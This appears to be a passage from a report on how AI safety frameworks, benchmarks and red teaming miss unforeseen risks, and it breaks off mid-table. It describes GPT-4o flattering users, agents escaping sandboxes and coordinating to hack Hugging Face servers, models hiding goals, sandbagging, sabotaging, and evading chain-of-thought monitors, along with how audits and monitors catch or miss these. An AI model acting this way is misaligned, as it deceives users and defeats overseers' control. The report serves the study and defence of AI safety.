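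Some other benchmarks go beyond prepared questions, but many of these still look for new examples of a known risk. For instance, a program might keep rewriting a forbidden request until the model answers it. It can find thousands of new ways to make a model give dangerous advice without finding a new category of harm.

The figure of two in 210 is low partly because developers use benchmarks to compare models, so every model should face the same questions and scoring rules. An open-ended search might find different problems in each model and produce no common score. Developers can look for unexpected failures in other ways, such as open-ended red teaming, which a review of benchmarks would largely miss.

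Failing to disclose what a benchmark omits is harder to excuse. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) came with a statement of which risks they left out. Suppose a model passes a test of whether users can trick it into breaking its rules, but the test uses only single messages. If the test's makers say so, a company will know that it still has to test long conversations. Otherwise, the company might assume the result covers them.

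### What company frameworks track

Frontier safety frameworks matter more than most taxonomies because companies use them to decide which dangers could delay or prevent a model's release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a company 0% for a practice it did not mention, 10% for one it barely acknowledged, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

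Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, scored above 10% for explaining why they had left other risks out. Cohere did say that it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because studies of how likely these dangers are remain immature. Similar rules about evidence kept some emergencies off the British register.

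Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on identifying unknown risks, and the others scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of them describes a process designed to discover new risk categories.

Companies scored slightly better on a separate criterion about looking for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50%. Meta describes workshops with experts and allows for "entirely new risk domains" in its assessments. But the process for adding them starts only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that supplied one crucial new step and left people to do the rest would not trigger it.

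A company that scored zero may still search, because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot of other material. For example, a 2022 research paper in which Anthropic described open-ended red teaming did not count. A framework can also overstate what a company does. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

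The zeros still matter in practice because a company that searches for new risks voluntarily can stop when money or time runs short, and outsiders may never find out. If the company had published a commitment to search, employees and regulators could cite it.

The twelve are also among the more open developers. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published them by the time of the assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

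### How persuasion left the list and came back

OpenAI once had a process of the kind that Stelling and colleagues were looking for. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included the search for unknown risks as one of five main elements. OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories and admitted that its existing ones were "almost certainly not exhaustive". The 2025 version that Stelling and colleagues scored did not include those commitments.

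The table follows the categories in several frameworks.

| Framework | Categories with their own thresholds | What changed or stood out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, model autonomy | Promised a search for new categories |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Dropped persuasion and the promised search |
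| OpenAI, May 2026 (a separate framework) | Cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control | Brought back manipulation, without thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, AI research, harmful manipulation | Added manipulation |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN weapons, automated AI research | Kept cyber operations under study |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds and safeguards for only three "Tracked Categories". OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks. Fortune (2025) reported that other experts welcomed the update for its clearer categories and its attention to new threats such as AI systems that copy themselves.

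Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Both companies had recognised the risk, but OpenAI decided that it belonged somewhere else, which makes it an excluded risk there.

In May 2026 OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its new *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It defines manipulation as strategically distorting human behaviour, for example through election interference, and says its approach to this risk "remains exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and describes three tiers of capability only for the other three categories. For manipulation, it expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

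Monitoring is a reasonable choice for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. But it would not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerously persuasive model, because the company has not said how persuasive is too persuasive. The new category also requires much less preparation than the others, so counting categories would overstate how far OpenAI has filled the gap.

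Counting categories can also mislead, because a longer list with looser definitions could lead to less action than a shorter, more precise one. When Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, it made some existing entries vaguer. It replaced two thresholds for cyber attacks, which had numerical benchmarks, with a single shared definition. The old version also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress in AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while the new one refers only to "historical rates".

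Anthropic released a third version of its framework in February 2026, too late for Stelling and colleagues to score. They note that the company dropped its commitment to pause development whether or not competitors also paused, and that it published a long explanation. A similar explanation would be useful whenever a company removes a risk category from its framework.

### The case for a short list

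Companies have good reasons to keep their lists short. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the 2025 changes as a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most.

A company has to develop tests, set thresholds and build safeguards for each category it tracks. A team of 12 specialists could assign four people to each of three categories, but if it covered all 24 of the MIT subdomains, each person would have to handle two. Many of those subdomains, such as unfair discrimination, also have their own laws, researchers and teams within companies, so a framework for catastrophic risks does not need to repeat all of that work.

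The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to defend. People usually have no good way to measure a new kind of danger when they first notice it, so the rule tends to exclude the newest risks. It could also discourage a company from developing a test, since a successful test would oblige the company to act on the results. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible excludes dangers that build up slowly and that people could in principle undo. Persuasion might fail either requirement. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI gives its criteria but does not explain which ones the excluded risks fail.

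OpenAI's partial solution is a second list, called "Research Categories", for risks that it does not yet understand well or cannot yet test. These risks include autonomous replication, attempts to get around safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. The company is developing threat models and tests for them. The list resembles the reserve list that British officials keep for the national risk register.

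However, a reserve list can hold only risks that somebody has already named. The workstream OpenAI promised in 2023 was supposed to look for risks that nobody had named yet. The case for a short list doesn't count against this search, because a company could keep its main list at three categories and still pay a few people to look for a fourth.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California have both made frontier safety frameworks part of their law, but they treat unnamed risks differently.

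Developers can choose to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These developers must also search for other risks.

1. They compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They have to consider outside research as well as what they know about their own model and similar ones.
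2. They study the features of each risk, such as how quickly the harm could spread and whether people could reverse it.
3. They decide which risks are "systemic", meaning that they come from the most advanced models and could have a large effect across the EU. Those go through the full assessment.

The Code also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. As written, this goes well beyond what the twelve frameworks promised. The main weakness is the third step, where the developer judges which risks count, so a company that wants a short list can consider twenty candidates and reject them all.

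California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for "catastrophic risk" and follow it. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

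Harmful manipulation is not on California's list, and the law does not require developers to look for categories beyond it. A risk that nobody could have foreseen falls outside the law's definition. The entry for evading control is broad enough to include some dangers that nobody has described in detail, but a new kind of harm from a model that did exactly what its user asked might not fit any entry.

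Developers must review their frameworks every year and explain any significant changes. Stelling and colleagues report that fines can reach $1 million per violation, although it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could discourage companies from promising to search for unknown risks, because only companies that make this promise can be fined for searching badly.

### Whether newer frameworks have closed the gap

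OpenAI's May 2026 framework gives an early indication of how a company responds to these laws. OpenAI says it identifies risks through its own research, monitoring of released models, investigations of incidents and, where appropriate, advice from academics, industry bodies and governments. However, its published list contains only the four categories named in the Code.

OpenAI may have searched widely and found no other risk severe enough, or it may have started from the legal list and looked no further. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the company does not publish the candidates it rejected. The European regulator may know more, because the public framework summarises a longer one that OpenAI prepared under the Code.

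OpenAI's framework makes it easier to add a category once someone has noticed the need. The company will review the framework at least every 12 months, considering changes in what models can do and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Several people can propose an update, including the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer. OpenAI will publish its reasons for any significant change within 30 days. Unlike in 2023, however, the framework does not give anyone the specific job of looking for new categories.

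OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach. The company said so in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems and another approached the highest threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). On 1 September the company was still using the existing framework to assess its new model, Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

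OpenAI could use the rewrite to restore the search for new categories, reusing much of its wording from 2023. The commitment would be stronger if the company named the person responsible and published the risks it considered and rejected, with reasons. Other developers and researchers could then point out risks it had missed, or challenge a reason that no longer applied.

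## AI incidents that fell outside the existing tests

In April 2025, OpenAI put an update to ChatGPT through automated tests, expert review and a trial with real users. It released the update, found that the model flattered people, and withdrew it within days. First-hand accounts of this case and three others let readers compare what people had tested for with what happened. One of the four is a laboratory finding in which nobody was harmed, and in another the developers found the danger in their own tests.

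### GPT-4o's flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides praising users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

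OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual checks before a launch, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Staff run automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and experts talk to the model to see whether anything feels wrong. The safety tests that can block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of users then try the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.

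User ratings were an especially poor safeguard. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for this update, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a more flattering model, and a trial based on ratings then counts the flattery as an improvement. A bigger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. This is a common-cause failure, since the same human preference could distort both the training and the test of its results.

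OpenAI staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Some expert testers said the update felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update after weighing their concerns against good test scores and positive user feedback.

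The sycophancy failure was mainly an excluded risk. OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy, but its launch process prioritised other kinds of harm. Even where it had tests for misbehaviour such as deception, it used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Separately, the decision-makers knew that testers were uneasy but gave this too little weight. A sycophancy test might have turned that vague unease into a measurement they could weigh against the other results.

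OpenAI noticed the problem over the following weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. The GPT-5 system card, a safety report OpenAI published in August 2025, includes a sycophancy test on which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of emotional reliance for users under 18.

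The sycophancy test will help with a failure OpenAI has already had. Letting testers block a launch could also help with failures nobody has identified yet, as long as managers accept that some delays will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Restoring the old version may not have removed the whole problem. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, cites press reports that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions before the update. These anecdotes cannot show how common the problem was. But a company that compares each new version with the last one will notice a sudden change more easily than a fault that both versions share.

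### Emergent misalignment

Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that users had not asked for and were not told about. When the researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a set of questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Because of that selection, the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

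The flawed code alone did not cause the effect. In a comparison dataset, the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on those examples did not become broadly harmful, even though it had learned to write the same kind of code.

Before this result, a company that fine-tuned a model on code would have checked the code it wrote, but had little reason to check its answers to questions about humanity. Safety tests on the original model would not have caught the harmful answers either, because they appeared only after the fine-tuning.

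Before publishing, the team also checked whether other researchers had expected the result. It gave them a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising. This is better evidence about foresight than most inquiries can offer, because the researchers answered before they knew the outcome. Somebody outside the survey may still have expected the effect, but of the four cases, this is the closest to an unimagined risk.

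Later work partly explains the effect. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that this kind of fine-tuning strengthens a pattern inside the model associated with morally dubious characters in its training text. On this account, a model that learns to sabotage its users' code also learns to act like a character who would do that. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect.

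In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why emergent misalignment varies so much between questions. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before any narrow fine-tuning, and found that this activity could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but became less misaligned overall, and found no strong examples.

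If the predictions hold for other models, a developer could use them to decide which questions to test first after fine-tuning, but someone would still have to write the questions. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests of whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI wrote some of the tests after it had finished training the model. Six days after publication, it added a warning that finding no failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

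### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in isolated virtual computers without internet access. But agents got out of this environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

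The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been unable to contact each other found a shared place to leave messages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

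The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

One agent with an impossible task asked the others for help. Soon another agent was assigning work to hundreds of them, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others refused to take part, and a few objected to particular tactics.

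METR and OpenAI differ slightly on the agents' motive for the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. METR's investigators think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, because they had already found a way to produce the flags. The agents believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

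These agents continued after they had the answers because they mistakenly expected a further check. Their behaviour therefore depended on what they believed about the test as well as on its actual rules. A developer whose threat model includes agents stealing answers might miss this by assuming that they will stop once they have them.

#### What earlier threat models had named

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework anticipated several parts of this. It warned that a capable model might get past sandboxing (the isolation of a model's computer from other systems) and monitoring. It also listed hacking of the company's own infrastructure, long tasks done without human direction, and models that collude with the systems meant to oversee them. It did not describe hundreds of agents in separate tests finding each other and pooling their work.

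The framework also tied most safeguards to later stages. For models with "High" cyber capabilities, it required protection against misuse before release outside the company, and protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside it. It is unclear whether a safety test counts as large-scale use, even one with tens of thousands of agents. Developers run such tests to find out which safeguards a model needs, so they have to run the model before they know.

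The risk was therefore misrepresented. OpenAI had written about models escaping their restrictions, but its scenarios did not lead it to treat escapes during its own testing as likely. The company was already monitoring much of its agents' written reasoning (*chain of thought*) during training and everyday coding work, but it did not run those monitors on these tests.

#### Warnings inside the company

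OpenAI already had some of the knowledge that could have corrected the threat model. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp what the messages meant |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym test, who were using a shared service to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
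| 4–5 July | The overloaded service failed, and responders found that agents had gained control of it | Staff closed the weaknesses they had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | Staff stopped the tests, and the next day linked them to the Hugging Face break-in |

The coordination among agents was therefore also an unshared risk. Two groups of staff had seen it before July, but the leaders of the response did not know how significant it was. The way the company sorted incidents may have contributed to this. The July responders reasonably treated the event as a security problem and fixed the service, but agents that had learned to look for each other could look for another route. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

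Anthropic had reported similar behaviour, with agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR had recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A shared record of smaller incidents might have led OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to look at their test environments sooner.

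#### What OpenAI added

OpenAI paused some training and strengthened the isolation of its test environments. It also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and tests that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule also covers dangers that responders do not yet understand, because they must pause if they are still unsure. The people on call on 27 June had no such rule and let the test continue.

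OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour knowing what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch other unexpected behaviour. Monitoring may also become harder, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. The company now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them internally, and it plans audits for kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests may miss.

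The outside investigation was narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to events up to 13 July and to questions about the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their remit excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and investigation were effective. They relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. The timeline of earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone, although the company had little reason to invent warnings it had missed.

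### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unlike in the other three cases, the companies found the problem through their own checks, as both test what unreleased models can do in cryptography. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

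The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means replacing widely used algorithms in every product that relies on them. By contrast, a company can often fix a bug in its server in days. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Switching does not protect encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded and may be able to read later.

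OpenAI's 2025 framework only partly covers models that discover weaknesses in algorithms through mathematics. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it automates either whole cyber operations or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which on a generous reading includes a weakness in an algorithm. The "Critical" level concerns working exploits and new strategies for attacking well-protected systems, and OpenAI described it in the same terms when it placed Astra at that level in September 2026. Neither entry mentions mathematics, although a model could discover a serious weakness on paper without attacking any computer.

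Anthropic's May 2025 framework kept cyber operations under study but set no threshold for them, and the company has since replaced that framework. The joint statement does not say whether either company's current framework has an entry covering these findings.

The emphasis on computer systems may be partly due to hacking being easier to measure than mathematics. In a hacking test, the agent either retrieves the flag or does not, and software can score thousands of attempts. A mathematical result can take much more work to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack by running it, but that a subtle speed-up is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, though experts may still have to check that it proves the right statement. A framework that tracks only what developers can readily measure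 will therefore tend to favour hacking over mathematics.

There had been public signs for months. In mid-2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. A researcher had developed the attack with the company's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the internet was already moving to new algorithms. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems that cryptography depends on.

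In OpenAI's written framework, this is a misrepresented risk. An owner following the cybersecurity entry would have tested whether models can break into systems and worked to limit misuse, but might not have planned for replacing an algorithm across the internet. The companies did more than the document required by testing for the ability, telling the US government and restricting access to the results.

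The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Frameworks mostly cover whether a model is safe to release. In this case, keeping the model private would not have been enough, because the test had already produced information that the companies had to protect.

### Whether the events had been predicted

A sceptic could say that none of these risks had been missed, because somebody had predicted each event. By 2023, researchers had published evidence that models trained on human approval tend to flatter people. OpenAI described an agent that cheated at a boat-racing game about a decade before the Hugging Face break-in. After reading METR's findings, a curator at the forum LessWrong wrote in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* that what happened had been "predicted long ago".

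The same curator added that this was true only in outline, and admitted making no accurate predictions about details such as agents recruiting each other. The usefulness of such a general prediction depends on what a developer could have done with it.

| Case | What people had predicted | What a developer could have prepared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Training on approval encourages flattery | A sycophancy test before launch |
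| Emergent misalignment | Training can have unexpected side effects | Nothing specific |
| Hugging Face | Agents may cheat and escape their restrictions | Stronger isolation and monitoring during tests, though perhaps no search for messages between agents |
| Cryptography | AI that is good at mathematics may break ciphers | Tests with cryptographers and an earlier move to new standards |

The sceptic is right about three of the four cases, which makes the omissions harder to excuse. OpenAI needed a way to include known risks in its launch tests and to pass its staff's observations to the people in charge.

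Going through the Model Spec line by line and recording which test covers each rule, or why none does, would take little effort. It would have shown that no test covered sycophancy. A similar list of reports about agents' behaviour, with a named person responsible for following up each one, might have kept the May and June observations from getting lost.

Suppose researchers have described 500 ways in which AI could go wrong and a developer can test for only 50. If it chooses at random, it has a one in ten chance of covering whichever of the 500 happens next. If it misses that one, critics will find it in the literature and ask why the developer ignored it. Early incidents, even minor ones, are a better guide to what to test first than published descriptions alone, because they show that current models already behave in the ways described.

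These four cases are also famous, so they cannot show what share of AI surprises people had foreseen. Even a thorough search of the literature would have missed some surprises, such as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found it by taking a model trained to write code and asking it about unrelated subjects, which no checklist of the time would have given them a reason to do.

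## Red teaming for unknown AI failures

AI companies use red teaming to try to find surprises like emergent misalignment. Since 2022, OpenAI has invited outsiders to attack its models before release, and it lists the discovery of new risks among the benefits.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, a red team played the Soviet Union in simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming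 exercise yet.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming has become narrower. Red teams originally questioned the assumptions behind a plan, whereas most AI red teams look for flaws in a finished model. A team testing a medical chatbot might find that it sometimes gives the wrong dose, but is less likely to ask whether nurses will stop checking doses once they have the chatbot.

### Named risks and open-ended searches

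Much AI red teaming tests for a named risk, so the testers know which failure to try to produce. *Open-ended red teaming* also requires them to recognise a failure that nobody has described to them.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes two relevant findings. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found requests that got past its defences against sexual images, a new route to a harm already on OpenAI's list. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature noticed that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, which is closer to a new category of risk. The second finding shows that open-ended testing can uncover unexpected failures, but not how many others the testers missed.

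What testers can find depends partly on their instructions. OpenAI gives exploratory testers broad instructions and lets them try what they like, while more structured exercises specify the areas and threat models. But OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test and recruit testers with those areas in mind. For GPT-4 they prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking by AI. Outside testers can broaden the search, but a company that has never considered emotional dependence as a risk has little reason to invite a psychologist.

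When red teamers get access to a model also matters. Testing it before the company adds safeguards can reveal what it is able to do, although some of the results may be out of date by launch. Testing the released product is the most realistic, but by then the public is already using it.

Time limits can push testers towards easy targets. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one risk area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Harder areas may have gone untested. Subject experts, who usually had more time, chose different risks and explored them in more detail.

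*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how to look for failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a team that holds 1,000 typical conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. But in a product with a million conversations a day, it would occur about 100 times.

### Searching for a fault that someone has hidden

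In an ordinary red-teaming exercise, nobody can count the failures that the testers missed. An *auditing game* avoids this problem by having one group deliberately give a model a fault that another group has to find. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can measure whether the second group finds it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the software that grades AI answers, then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden aim. Those three could study the model's internal workings and search its training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. Four teams are too few to prove that this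 access made the difference, but the access probably helped a lot because the training data contained clues to the aim.

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers built AI agents that could play repeatedly. One agent found the aim in Marks's game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. Another agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to review many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

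*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task that the UK AI Security Institute set for human testers. The testers received five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid some of their abilities during tests. The organisers could also give any of the five odd habits as a distraction. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging all five.

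The organisers had designed those models to defeat the testers, so faults that arise by accident may be easier to find. The game also had only one team of testers, which is too few to estimate a reliable detection rate. The false accusations are still relevant to any open-ended search, because real models have many odd habits and a team has to decide which ones to investigate.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier problem. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to evade an audit, and mixed them with two ordinary models. Auditing software generated about 2,100 conversations with the five models. A researcher reviewed the results and classified all five correctly within two hours.

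The software's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The software had usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but this evidence was obscured when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Because the researcher knew to look for sabotage, the game mainly tested whether an audit can detect a danger specified in advance.

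AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool used a second AI model to write many different passages for the tested model to continue, and raised the rate to 58.0%.

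Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group the faults in a real model would resemble. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so stronger agents may do better.

In all these games, the organisers had to think of a fault before they could plant it. The games can therefore measure how well auditors find risks that the organisers didn't tell them about, but not risks that nobody has thought of.

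### How automated auditors search

Anthropic released Petri, an auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. A Petri audit has four steps.

1. A person writes a *seed*, a short instruction describing a situation to explore. For example, the model might work for a company and come across evidence of fraud in its files.
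2. An AI auditor plays the users and simulates the tools, and adapts the conversation to what the tested model does.
3. An AI judge scores each conversation for qualities such as deception and sycophancy.
4. People read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The first version of Petri came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic acknowledged was too few to explore many unusual situations. *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number to 181 and added subjects such as collusion between AI systems. Anthropic recommends writing seeds by brainstorming widely, studying real incidents, reading safety research and talking to colleagues. The search therefore still depends on people's ability to think of situations.

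An automated search can still find behaviours that nobody had listed. For example, few risk registers would have included conversations drifting towards spiritual themes, a "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic says its red-teaming agent found in Claude.

Known concerns can narrow the search at two points. If nobody writes a seed about copies of a model leaving each other messages, the auditor may never create that situation. If the judge has no suitable scale, a strange conversation may get low scores and go unread. A catch-all scale can help with the second problem. In the sabotage game, the researcher found many of the incriminating conversations by looking at high scores for "unprompted bizarre behavior".

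Sheshadri and colleagues measured how an investigator agent performs when it starts from the results of someone else's search. They gave the agent summaries of conversations based on Petri's default seeds, which mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. The table compares the agent's performance with and without these summaries.

| What the agent had | Success across all models | Found "defers to users" (64 attempts) | Found "cares about animal welfare" (64 attempts) |
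|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% | 17 | 60 |
| Ordinary conversation and Petri summaries | 30.9% | 41 | 37 |

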